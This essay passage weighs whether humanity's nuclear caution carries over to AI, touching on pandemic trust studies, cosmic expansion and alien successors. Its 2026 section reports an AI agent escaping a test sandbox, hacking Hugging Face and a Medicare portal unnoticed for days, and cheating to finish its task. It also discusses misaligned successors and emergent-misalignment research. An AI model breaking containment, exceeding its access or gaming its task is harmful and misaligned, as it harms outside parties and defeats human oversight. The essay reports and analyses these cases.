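If species differ in some general competence at handling danger, we might expect countries to as well. COVID-19 tested many of them at once. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study in *The Lancet*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It used estimates of infections and deaths that corrected for cases governments had missed. It adjusted infection rates for conditions such as season, altitude, population density and income, and adjusted the death rate among infected people for age and other influences on health.

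Next they looked for links between these results and 28 national characteristics, one at a time. These included two well-known sets of preparedness scores, the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation and the Global Health Security Index. Neither was associated with fewer infections or a lower death rate among the infected. Hospital beds and health spending didn't predict better results either.

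Countries where more people agreed that "most people can be trusted" had fewer COVID-19 infections, as did countries with more trust in government and less corruption. Bollyky and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, assuming that trust caused the difference. Infections worldwide would have been about 40% lower (uncertainty range 24% to 51%) with Denmark's level of trust in other people, and about 13% lower (6% to 18%) with its level of trust in government.

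The assumption may be wrong, because low trust tends to go with inequality and corruption, and testing each characteristic separately can't show which of them matters. Most of the variation between countries remained unexplained. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) report in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that better-prepared countries recorded their infections and deaths more fully, which could make them look worse than countries that missed more cases. Bollyky and colleagues tried to correct for missing cases, but their corrections came from a model.

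The result counts against the idea that prudence carries over from one danger to another. The scores measured preparation for pandemics but didn't predict how countries would do in one, so preparation for one danger seems unlikely to predict success against a different one. A country can have good laboratories and detailed plans and still use them late or badly. Trust is more promising because it isn't specific to disease. If it helps people follow rules, it might help with many dangers.

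But controlling a virus requires millions of people to change their behaviour, while controlling AI depends, at least at first, on a few companies and governments. People who trust one another might readily accept vaccines yet have no influence over a company in another country. For AI, it would be more useful to know how much rival laboratories and states trust each other, which the pandemic study didn't measure.

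### Are careful people careful about everything?

Psychologists have asked a similar question about individuals. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues tested 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two were questionnaire scales about attitudes, such as willingness to take risks with money or health. Nine came from tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and most of the tasks were played for real money. The other eight recorded risky habits, such as smoking and gambling.

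People who are more cautious than average on one measure are only slightly more likely than not to be so on another. The average correlation was 0.20 between two questionnaire scales, 0.08 between two task measures, and 0.06 between a questionnaire scale and a task measure. If caution were a single trait, these correlations would be close to 1. On standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.20 means that someone more cautious than average on one measure has about a 56% chance of being more cautious than average on the other. With a correlation of 0.06, the chance is about 52%.

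Frey and colleagues nevertheless found some general tendency. They fitted a model with one general factor that could influence every measure and seven narrower ones, for matters such as health, money, driving and work. The model explained 31% of the variation in the results, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. The general factor was also stable. When 109 of the participants retook the tests six months later, their scores on it correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones. But the general factor explained little or nothing about how people behaved in the tasks.

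Later research supports this. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures*, which covers 358 measures, found that people's reports of their attitudes and habits are fairly stable over time, while their behaviour in tasks is much less stable. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* found that people's attraction to risk only weakly predicts how often they take risks.

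Suppose a species' caution about one danger predicted its caution about another as weakly as a person's caution on one questionnaire scale predicts their caution on another. Then 56% of species that were prudent with nuclear weapons would also be prudent with AI, compared with 44% of those that were reckless. In the earlier example, surviving eighty years with nuclear weapons raised the share of prudent species from 20% to 34%, but the share that would be prudent with AI would rise only from 46% to 48%. Even if long survival were good evidence of prudence with nuclear weapons, it would be very weak evidence of prudence with AI.

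But there are good reasons not to take that figure as an estimate. Differences between people may be a poor guide to differences between species. Two kinds of caution could be almost unrelated among humans and still be correlated across species, if some species evolved to be much more cautious than others about everything. The volunteers were also young, healthy adults playing for modest sums, not making decisions on behalf of a civilization, and the researchers did not seek out extreme risk-takers.

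A species also acts through its institutions. Savitsky's temperament mattered on B-59, but so did the number of officers who had to agree. A group's rules can make it much more careful than its typical member, or more reckless. The pandemic study comes closer to testing the effect of institutions, but its 177 countries could copy one another's methods and share vaccines, so they weren't independent cases either.

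### How developers and governments handled AI in 2026

The most direct evidence of whether humanity's nuclear caution carries over is what people are doing with AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could use it to secure their software, and cited a leap in the model's ability to hack. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. The restriction cost Anthropic potential sales, but it gave defenders about two months before the company launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

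A second example came in December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. In the first half of 2027, both plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the government coordinated to calm public fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

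These are steps a prudent species would take, and two fierce competitors took them together. But the companies restricted publication and access without promising to stop the research. They argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Cryptographers do have good reason to look for weaknesses, because people come to trust a code when it survives attacks. But the companies' reasoning would also justify continuing almost any dangerous research that a rival might pursue, which is how an arms race keeps going.

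In a worse case that year, OpenAI admitted in July that one of its AI agents had broken out of a closed environment during a security test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). According to a Reuters investigation that Moon (2026) describes in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, the agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed. The security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *What OpenAI’s rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had cheated to complete its task rather than rebelled. His account makes the agent's motives less alarming, but both the containment and the human monitoring still failed.

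The incident led OpenAI to review earlier runs, where it found another breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs this breach from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

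OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't tell Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It sent an email to an address where members of the public can report security problems. Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, didn't see the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

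The 84-day delay was short compared with the many years that Petrov's false alarm remained secret. OpenAI also looked for further breaches after the first, as learning from a near miss requires. But the Soviet officers knew at the time that something had gone wrong, while OpenAI took almost two months to discover that its agent had broken into a foreign government's system. A more capable agent could do a great deal in that time.

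### Old institutions and new ones

Some institutions from the early nuclear age now deal with AI. The US National Security Agency, founded in 1952, has set out how to replace the weakened cryptography. Services Australia reported the Medicare breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, whose origins go back to 1947. These agencies know how to keep secrets and defend networks. The companies handled the cryptographic findings similarly to how governments have long handled sensitive weapons research.

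AI governance has not adopted the part of the nuclear system that made rivals answerable to each other. No treaty limits how capable an AI system may be, and no AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency has the right to inspect developers around the world. Nuclear treaties bound the governments that owned the weapons, whereas private companies build the most capable AI. Governments are therefore creating new institutions for AI, most of them national or regional.

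The European Union has gone furthest in giving its regulators legal powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU could open formal investigations of both companies as early as December over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such incidents. Some argue that its research exemption excludes them, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If they are right, the law would cover models on sale but not the tests in which the most dangerous models are likely to misbehave first.

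Proposals elsewhere are more ambitious but further from taking effect. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a compact on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems, but Congress has not passed it.

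AI regulation has moved at least as quickly as nuclear regulation did. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work 12 years after the first bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed 11 years later. The EU had enforceable rules for general-purpose AI less than four years after ChatGPT's release. But the first nuclear powers needed scarce materials and large factories, and the basic weapon changed little while diplomats negotiated. AI developers release stronger models every few months, so rules written for one generation of models may have to govern a very different one.

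Australia may provide an early test of whether a modest scare is enough. After the Medicare breach, its government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the case for the AI safety legislation the government hopes to introduce in 2027.

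## Would cautious species build successors at all, and would theirs spread?

The calculations so far assume that a species that reaches the AI transition builds successors. A prudent species might postpone AI for a very long time, or decide never to build anything more capable than itself. The most careful species might then leave no successors, and anyone who judged species by the machines they left behind would miss them. Careful successors might also be slow to spread into space. Either possibility could undermine the last step of the inference, that the successors of peaceful species come to hold much of the inhabited universe.

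### Refusing AI altogether

Soares doubts that a species like ours could refuse forever to build advanced AI, because software is hard to keep from spreading. He favours delay, and in 2022 he saw few people arguing for permanent refusal. Refusal seems to have gained some supporters since then, given the American bill to ban superintelligence.

A ban also has to last a very long time to count as refusal. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone breaks it, half of such bans fail within about 700 years. A ban has at least an even chance of lasting a million years only if the yearly chance of a breach is about one in 1.4 million or less. Most refusals would therefore turn out to be delays over the timescales that matter here. The delay would probably end when some careless group broke the ban, perhaps in secret and in a hurry, so a prudent species could keep a ban for a thousand years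 and still end up with the kind of successor a reckless species builds.

Soares thinks refusing to build superintelligence would be a mistake even if it were possible. He estimates that the danger from aliens and their AI would leave a species without superintelligence only a 20% chance of keeping control of its region. Even if no aliens or alien AI ever came, he guesses that a future without superintelligence would be worth orders of magnitude less than one that used it well, partly because humans can hold fewer than ten things in mind at once.

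In such a future, he expects ordinary humans would eventually settle a great many stars and live well there if people could always leave a failing society and start another elsewhere. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that civilization would get stuck in a bad state. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* makes a related argument to people who care about the very distant future. If some of the best futures require advanced AI, a species that never builds it could miss out on an enormous amount of value.

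Refusing to build AI looks much better if alignment is nearly impossible, a possibility Aldred raised in his comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*. Suppose a species values a future with an aligned successor at 1, a future with a misaligned one at 0, and a future in which it refuses to build AI and keeps control at 0.1. With Soares's 20% chance of keeping control, refusal is worth 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, so the species should build AI only if its chance of alignment is above 2%. In the earlier example, prudent species had a 3% chance when alignment was hard, which would narrowly favour building.

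The answer changes if the species is happy with life as it is and considers a future without superintelligence just as good. It would then refuse to build a successor whenever its chance of alignment was below 20%. It might also care little about distant aliens. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that our descendants would first meet an expansionist civilization in roughly 200 million to two billion years. A species that thought mainly about its next million years could ignore that meeting, and would have even more reason to refuse. So we can't predict from prudence alone whether a species would build a successor. We would also need to know how hard alignment was and what the species wanted from the future.

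### Counting species, successors or space

Refusing to build AI changes the results a lot under some ways of counting civilizations and little under others. Take the earlier thousand species, 340 prudent and 660 reckless, with a moderately hard alignment problem that 70% of prudent builders and 10% of reckless builders solve. Now suppose that 40% of the prudent species refuse to build AI and that every reckless species builds it. Suppose also that half of the aligned successors built by prudent species stay close to home, while all other successors expand and end up with equal amounts of space. These new numbers are invented, as the earlier ones were.

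| Civilization | Number | Share of all civilizations | Share of successors | Share of space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent species that refused AI | 136 | 14% | none | almost none |
| Aligned successor, prudent makers | 143 | 14% | 17% | 9% |
| Misaligned successor, prudent makers | 61 | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Aligned successor, reckless makers | 66 | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Misaligned successor, reckless makers | 594 | 59% | 69% | 75% |

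Prudent species made up 34% of those that reached the AI transition. Their values survive in 28% of civilizations, counting the species that refused AI, but their aligned successors hold only 9% of the space. If no prudent species had refused, they would have built 238 aligned successors instead of 143. If Soares's guess about how often a species without superintelligence keeps control is right, only about 27 of the 136 that refused would still hold their regions in the end.

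The real shares of space could be far more lopsided. In the model by Hanson and colleagues, each expansionist civilization eventually controls between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They put the average galaxy at about 100 million stars, so even the lower figure comes to ten trillion stars. If there were a million peaceful civilizations for every one that expanded, and each peaceful one stayed at a single star, nearly all civilizations would be peaceful, but the peaceful ones would together hold about one ten-millionth of the stars.

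Most old civilizations could therefore be peaceful, as Sagan claimed, even if most of the space that civilizations occupy belongs to ones that aren't. An astronomer listening for signals from nearby stars would care about the number of civilizations, but the space each one occupies is the better measure for predicting which values will shape most of the universe or who might one day arrive here.

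Accidents matter much more when civilizations are counted by how much territory they hold. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, points out that a powerful AI would tend to gather resources whatever its goal, unless its makers had carefully designed it not to. Even if most advanced species had no worldly ambitions, an AI that one of them built carelessly could become one of the largest visible things in the universe. It could hold more planets than a thousand species that were each content with one.

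### Do the keenest expanders win?

Buhler argues that we should expect values that favour expansion to be overrepresented among the civilizations that expand most. Spreading is useful for almost any goal because it brings resources, but some values encourage it more than others. A civilization that prizes expansion for its own sake will probably spread faster than one that sees its own arrival as a kind of pollution. Buhler considers the thesis trivially true but is very unsure how strong the effect is.

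The effect can operate between civilizations, because the keenest expanders take the most territory. It can also operate within a civilization, where the groups keenest on expansion gradually gain control of resources unless something fixes the civilization's values early. Buhler thinks competition within a civilization would have far more influence if values stayed open to change, because it leaves much more room for selection. One commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* guessed that the effect is fairly weak within civilizations and extremely weak between them. The commenter's only example was humanity, where the people competing to control advanced AI seem keener on expansion than average, but not drastically.

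An aligned successor that permanently kept its makers' values would fix those values early and would then compete only with other civilizations. That helps a cautious species if competition between civilizations is weak.

Buhler later suggests that concern about causing suffering is especially likely to lose out. Imagine two groups of colonizers who both want to fill the stars with happy lives, but only one also wants to avoid suffering. If colonization causes some suffering along with the happiness, that group has to hold back or find a method that causes less. The indifferent group can leave at once, so it would tend to win the race for space.

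In 2012, Carl Shulman had already given a reason to expect this kind of disadvantage to be tiny. He imagined the Eudaimonians, who want to create rich and happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can travel like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start creating those lives. Their probes have to carry a few extra instructions, which might slow them by a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, much less than the random variation in the distances between stars.

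Shulman's reply depends on the reachable universe being finite. In unlimited space, even a speed advantage of a trillionth would eventually be decisive, because the faster civilization would surround the slower one and take nearly everything beyond it. But space is expanding, which will carry distant galaxies out of reach before that can happen. Shulman also expected the probes to keep their purpose over such distances, since computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors in a way that living things can't. A reader objected that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control, and was told that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

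Buhler accepts that Shulman's reply works for some values, but doubts that colonizers who care about suffering could put off dealing with all their worries. They would have to think about how to avoid wars before they met any potential enemies. If their probes used simulated minds to plan the journey, the colonizers would have to make sure beforehand that those minds didn't suffer. They might also want extra protection against tampering, because a corrupted version of their project could be worse, by their standards, than no project.

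Most of these worries call for thought before departure, so they would delay the launch without slowing the probes. A lower speed would be a much greater disadvantage. Suppose two civilizations start at the same time, a billion light-years apart, and one expands at nearly the speed of light while the other is 1% slower. The faster one could get around the slower one and cut it off only at 99 billion light-years beyond the slower one's home. According to Olson, nothing that sets out today can get farther than about 16.7 billion light-years, measured by the present distances between galaxies, so the slower civilization could still expand to that limit on its far side. If it were 10% slower, its rival would cut it off nine billion light-years out. In this example, the slower civilization gets cut off before reaching the limit if it is more than about 6% slower.

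Values can also rule out some steps entirely. Another commenter on Buhler's post wondered how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. If there are many, a civilization that rejects one can take another. But if the only route required running huge numbers of suffering minds, civilizations that refused would fall permanently behind those that didn't.

### What ten thousand years of caution would cost

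If two civilizations expand at the same speed, a late start costs the second one a fixed distance. Suppose they are D light-years apart, both expand at nearly the speed of light, and one starts d years late. The early civilization has already covered about d light-years by then, and the two split the remaining gap equally. Ignoring the expansion of space, the late starter's reach towards its rival is

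(D − d) ÷ 2

If two civilizations are one billion light-years apart and one starts expanding 10,000 years later, about as long as humans have farmed, the late starter reaches 499,995,000 light-years towards its rival instead of 500,000,000. It loses 5,000 light-years, or 0.001% of its reach. Olson's formula for the volumes that two such civilizations finally hold, which unlike this calculation allows for the expansion of space, gives nearly the same answer: the late starter loses about 0.001% of its total volume.

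The late starter also loses the galaxies that move out of reach while it waits. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts this loss at about one part in five billion each year. This agrees with Olson's limit of 16.7 billion light-years, because each year of waiting shortens that radius by one light-year and so shrinks the reachable volume by about three parts in 16.7 billion. Over 10,000 years, the loss is 0.0002%.

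Together, the two losses are a little over a thousandth of one percent. Ten thousand years of extra care would therefore be worthwhile even if it raised a species' chance of aligning its successor only from 50% to 50.001%, as long as the species was safe from other dangers while it waited. Luck in timing matters far more than a pause of that length. In two of the scenarios simulated by Hanson and colleagues, the middle half of expansionist civilizations begin over a period of about 2.6 billion years in one and 6 billion years in the other.

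The same delay costs more when the rival is closer:

| Distance to the rival | Reach that the late starter loses in that direction |
|---|---|
| 1 billion light-years | 0.001% |
| 100 million light-years | 0.01% |
| 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of our Galaxy | 10% |
| 10 light-years | all of it |

Alien rivals are probably at the distant end of this range. Soares reasons that the nearest aliens are likely more than 100 million light-years away, and that their head start in years is probably smaller than their distance in light-years. If it were larger, and they expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would already be here.

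Caution is a serious disadvantage among rivals on the same planet, though only a slight one between worlds. Light travels halfway round the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, so the first group to build a powerful AI could act against the others almost at once. A delay of ten thousand years would be decisive, and a few months might be enough in the sort of races that Riché describes.

This makes competent institutions more valuable than patience alone. A species that can agree to wait loses almost nothing to distant aliens, but a careful company or country that waits alone may lose everything to a neighbour, leaving the species with the neighbour's AI. Refusing to build successors, having a reckless minority at home or preferring to stay put would reduce a prudent species' share of the universe much more than starting late, so a late start is unlikely to be the reason if such species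 end up with little.

### Would a prudent successor want to spread?

A prudent successor might have good reason to expand beyond its home star system, because a civilization spread over many stars is hard to destroy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes expansion as a form of insurance, in which robots carry a civilization's knowledge and the genetic records of its living things beyond the reach of any local disaster. This could require few resources. Sending a ten-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as a square kilometre of solar collector near the Earth receives in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years.

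The same paper predicts that a careful civilization would keep close control over self-copying probes. Sagan and Newman had warned that such probes could spread dangerously through the Galaxy if they multiplied without limit. In the paper's scenario, each successful probe makes only two or three more, and the civilization can shut any of them down. There would still be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

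If a civilization's probes spread at 1% of the speed of light and a much faster rival started a billion light-years away, the civilization would hold a region only about ten million light-years in radius before the rival surrounded it. That region would be large enough to protect it against natural disasters, but it would be a very small share of the space both could have reached. Prudent successors could match their rivals' speed, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do, but they would have to want the territory or fear what others would do with it.

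### Do fast expanders have to be conspicuous?

The evidence for or against expansionist civilizations depends partly on whether we could see them. *The future of intelligence in the Universe* (Friederich and Wenmackers, 2023) examines which properties a civilization would need to dominate the universe. Two of these follow from simple selection: expanding at close to the highest practical speed, and lasting at least until it meets others like itself. In the model by Hanson and colleagues, such civilizations also visibly change the space they hold, stop new civilizations from arising there, and appear at a rate that grows as a power of time.

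Friederich and Wenmackers doubt that all five properties are likely to hold together. Even if each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only 33% of the time. They also consider whether speed and long life might be incompatible. In 1983 Sagan and Newman extended Sagan's argument about peaceful survivors to space, concluding that the societies able to colonize the Galaxy are those least likely to build an empire there.

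Friederich and Wenmackers note that this argument would have to hold without exception. If 999 out of 1,000 aggressive civilizations destroyed themselves and the remaining one expanded across 100,000 galaxies, it would occupy more space than any number of peaceful civilizations that stayed at home there. Even if a filter removes nearly all aggressive species, so that most survivors are peaceful, an aggressive one can still occupy most of the universe.

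Friederich and Wenmackers also doubt that fast expanders must be conspicuous. One argument is that rapid expansion takes so much energy that a civilization would have to enclose whole stars to collect it. They reply that building these structures would take time, and that small probes could run on fuel gathered from planets. Another argument is that only a civilization that wanted to transform all matter into something it valued would expand so fast. But curiosity or self-defence could also be a motive, and neither would require visible changes to the stars.

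A civilization that hoped to live alongside others might have good reason to keep its changes small. If it dramatically altered its region, others might want to stay out, or might conclude that it meant to keep everything for itself and respond with hostility. Because coexistence can benefit both sides and a fight for sole possession can't, Friederich and Wenmackers guess that the most successful expanders would aim to share space at least some of the time. They admit this is highly speculative, though no more so than the reasons for expecting conspicuous expanders. If they are right, the successors of peaceful species could be widespread and hard to see.

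Hanson and colleagues base their argument for expansionist civilizations on how early humanity appeared, not on observations of such civilizations. If intelligent life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared somewhere by time t grows as t^n. With six such steps, doubling the time makes the chance 64 times higher. Since many stars will shine for far longer than the Sun, most civilizations should appear long after ours. They explain our early arrival by proposing that expansionist civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent later species from evolving.

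Friederich and Wenmackers object that the same style of reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. If expansionist civilizations fill the universe, most of the intelligent beings who ever exist will live in one, much later than we do. Our not living in one would then count against the theory. Whether our early date is evidence for expansionists depends heavily on their prior probability, which nobody knows.

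Quiet expansion also makes it unclear what we should conclude from an empty sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that if even one old civilization within range had sent probes, they should have reached us by now, however discreet they were, because crossing the Galaxy at 1% of the speed of light takes only about ten million years. The lack of any known artefact would suggest that no such civilization arose nearby. Friederich and Wenmackers doubt that we could recognize the traces of a civilization that wished to be inconspicuous, even within the Solar System.

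## Would an aligned successor of a peaceful species be peaceful?

However far successors spread, their neighbours' safety depends on what those successors want. An aligned successor keeps its makers' values, so it is only as peaceful as those values are. Parents can be peaceful or warlike and successors can be aligned or misaligned, which gives four cases:

| Parent | Aligned successor | Misaligned successor |
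|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Peaceful towards whoever its makers' goodwill covered | Has goals its makers would reject, so their peacefulness tells us little about it |
| Warlike | Warlike, and much better at war than its makers | Has goals its makers would reject, and could be more dangerous than they were or less |

A warlike species that succeeded at alignment would be terrible news for its neighbours, who might have been safer if it had failed.

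A species passes its peaceful or warlike character on to its successor only if alignment succeeds. Suppose 30% of species, peaceful or warlike, align their successors, and 10% of misaligned successors happen to be peaceful. A peaceful species then has a 37% chance of a peaceful successor, and a warlike species has a 7% chance. The 30-point gap equals the share of species that succeed at alignment, and it doesn't depend on how many misaligned successors are peaceful.

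### Goodwill, fear and force

A street may be quiet because the residents wish each other well, because each knows the others would hit back, or because a strong police force patrols it. All three streets would look the same to a visitor. But if one resident became far stronger than the neighbours and the police together, only the first street would be sure to stay quiet.

A successor with no equal is in that resident's position. If its makers kept the peace because they wished others no harm, an aligned successor will wish the same. If they kept it because they feared retaliation, the successor can attack while keeping their values, because its odds of success are better than theirs were. By the earlier formula for a nuclear first strike, raising the chance of success from 50% to 99.9% makes an attack worthwhile for a prize about a thousandth as valuable. Fear could still restrain several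 equally strong successors that emerged together, but only from attacking each other.

If a central power imposes peace on a species, it is harder to judge whether the successor would be peaceful, because the successor would probably take its values from whoever held that power. A world federation whose members hated war might pass on that hatred, but a dictatorship that had crushed all its rivals might pass on a readiness to use force.

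We can't tell from a long nuclear peace which of these a species had, since the traits that Oesterheld links to peacefulness range from democracy to global authoritarianism. They also include having few differences in values to begin with. A species whose members had always agreed would have had no practice at living with anyone who wanted something different.

Goodwill can also be less sincere than it looks. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people have practical reasons to share the moral views of those around them, since unusual views make trade and cooperation harder. But outward conformity can turn into real belief. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A species forced into peace might similarly come to value it if the peace lasted for several generations. If AI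 arrives only eighty years after nuclear weapons, the species may hand over power before its values have changed.

### Grudging neighbours

Even sincere goodwill may not extend to other species. Soares guesses that most aliens solve alignment, but he is much less confident that they would be pleased to meet us. He tentatively guesses that many would trade with us grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller fraction would be friendly. He imagines ant-people who would like to murder humans and lay eggs in the corpses, and who trade with us only because we are too well defended.

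He suspects human concern for strangers came from an unusual combination of conditions. Our ancestors' success depended on people outside their own families. They weren't clever enough to calculate what each favour would gain them, so they evolved a more general kindness. Then they developed so quickly that natural selection had no time to narrow it. A species without this history could cooperate very well among its own members and care about nobody else.

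Soares still doesn't expect much war between old civilizations. He thinks they would all have reached the limits of technology by the time they met, that none could easily destroy a rival spread over many galaxies, and that all would gain more from trade. The borders between them could therefore be peaceful even if few of them wished each other well. But this kind of peace doesn't protect anyone who can't hit back. In another of his examples, the ant-people are about to wipe out a young species, the Fuzzies, inside their own territory. Soares thinks a kinder civilization should bargain for the Fuzzies' lives, which helps only if there is one within reach.

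Humans would be in the Fuzzies' position if an old civilization arrived today. Sagan meant his argument to reassure a young species about much older ones, but it offers no such reassurance if an older species' successor is peaceful only towards its equals.

A successor may have reasons other than kindness to spare the weak. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that very powerful civilizations or other beings probably exist somewhere, and that their shared preferences may amount to norms. Some of them might adjust what they do in their own regions according to how they expect others to behave elsewhere. A superintelligence that cared about those regions would then have a practical reason to respect the norms even where nobody could punish it. This could restrain the successor of a warlike species too. But nobody knows whether such norms exist, or whether they would protect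 a species as young as ours.

Bostrom also thinks an AI's cooperativeness may matter more than its goals, and that it depends partly on how easily those goals can be satisfied. Most humans would much prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred. A successor with the same preference would have little reason to gamble on a war with an equal. If it already held trillions of stars, it would also gain almost nothing by seizing one more inhabited planet, so even slight goodwill might be enough to stop it, but without any goodwill it would have no reason to leave the planet alone.

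### Why Soares prefers aliens to misaligned AI

Soares would rather a random evolved species controlled a large region of space than a misaligned AI did, even though the species might trade with others only grudgingly. He expects evolved minds to have more in common with us because similar processes shaped them. Natural selection favours whatever persists and reproduces, and in social animals this can produce attachments that humans would recognize. Developers train AI to do well at tasks chosen because they seemed to require intelligence. Soares expects the goals an AI picks up in training to overlap much less with ours, and his standard example of the result is a universe filled with tiny, pointless molecular structures.

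He also doubts that such an AI would be conscious. He is about 90% confident that if someone produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs at random, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

Shared values can also make the future worse. A sadist cares about suffering, while a maker of molecular structures does not, so Soares expects conscious aliens to produce both the best and the worst non-human futures. He guesses that the overlap in values helps on balance. But he still expects a great loss of value if an alien species' considered wishes shape the future instead of humanity's, and another great loss if a misaligned AI shapes it instead of the aliens. His essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* therefore warns against destroying ourselves and hoping that aliens will settle our part of the universe.

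His ranking measures how good the resulting futures would be by human standards, which isn't quite the same as how safe the neighbours would be. A grudging alien successor might kill a weak neighbouring species just as surely as an AI that would use the species' atoms for something else.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the idea of an AI with a single simple goal. An agent with only one goal would face an astronomical number of possible steps towards it. Humans narrow the search with many separate values, which often conflict but each respond to a different kind of situation. The paper regards this variety as essential to intelligence in an unpredictable world, and argues that language models succeed because they too adapt to context in ways no single goal could describe. If that is right, a misaligned successor might have interests as varied as an evolved creature's.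 The future it created would probably be less monotonous than the one Soares fears, but its values would not necessarily be kind.

### Different failures or the same failure?

Misaligned successors might want many different things, as Aldred expected. But Bostrom raises the possibility that almost all the alignment failures that actually happen, in every civilization, produce AIs misaligned in the same direction. Some goals may be much easier than others for a learning system to acquire by mistake.

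In a hypothetical group of 100 successors, 30 are aligned and 70 are not. The 70 have 70 different goals if the errors are scattered, but much the same goal if the errors run in one direction. The character of the parent species, gentle or cruel, doesn't influence those goals in either case, but the universe looks far more uniform in the second. An astronomer who found several old civilizations behaving alike might conclude that only one kind of species survives, when many kinds had made the same mistake.

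Successors that shared a goal might be at peace with each other, depending on the goal. Two people who both want a painting to hang in a public museum can work together, while two who each want it in their own home are rivals. Bostrom's example of the second kind is a group of AIs that each have the preference "I want high reward". They would describe their goals in identical words but might still fight over resources. If the goal were of the first kind, old civilizations could be peaceful neighbours even if none of their ancestors had been peaceful. Bostrom adds that if AIs of this sort were already dominant, they might prefer that new civilizations fail at alignment too.

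Some evidence suggests that AI systems built by different developers grow more alike. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the preferences of language models become more similar as the models get larger. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by ability and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more capable models made more similar mistakes on multiple-choice tests.

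Failures of alignment can also resemble each other. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a language model that gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about just one. Versions trained separately, on material such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice, had changed internally in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against a baseline of 0.11.

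Nadaf then compared the original model's internal activity when it treated a speaker as reckless with its activity when it treated the same speaker as careful. The difference lay along a few directions that were much the same for four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout the bad training cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The original model apparently already contained something like a reckless character, which different kinds of bad training brought out.

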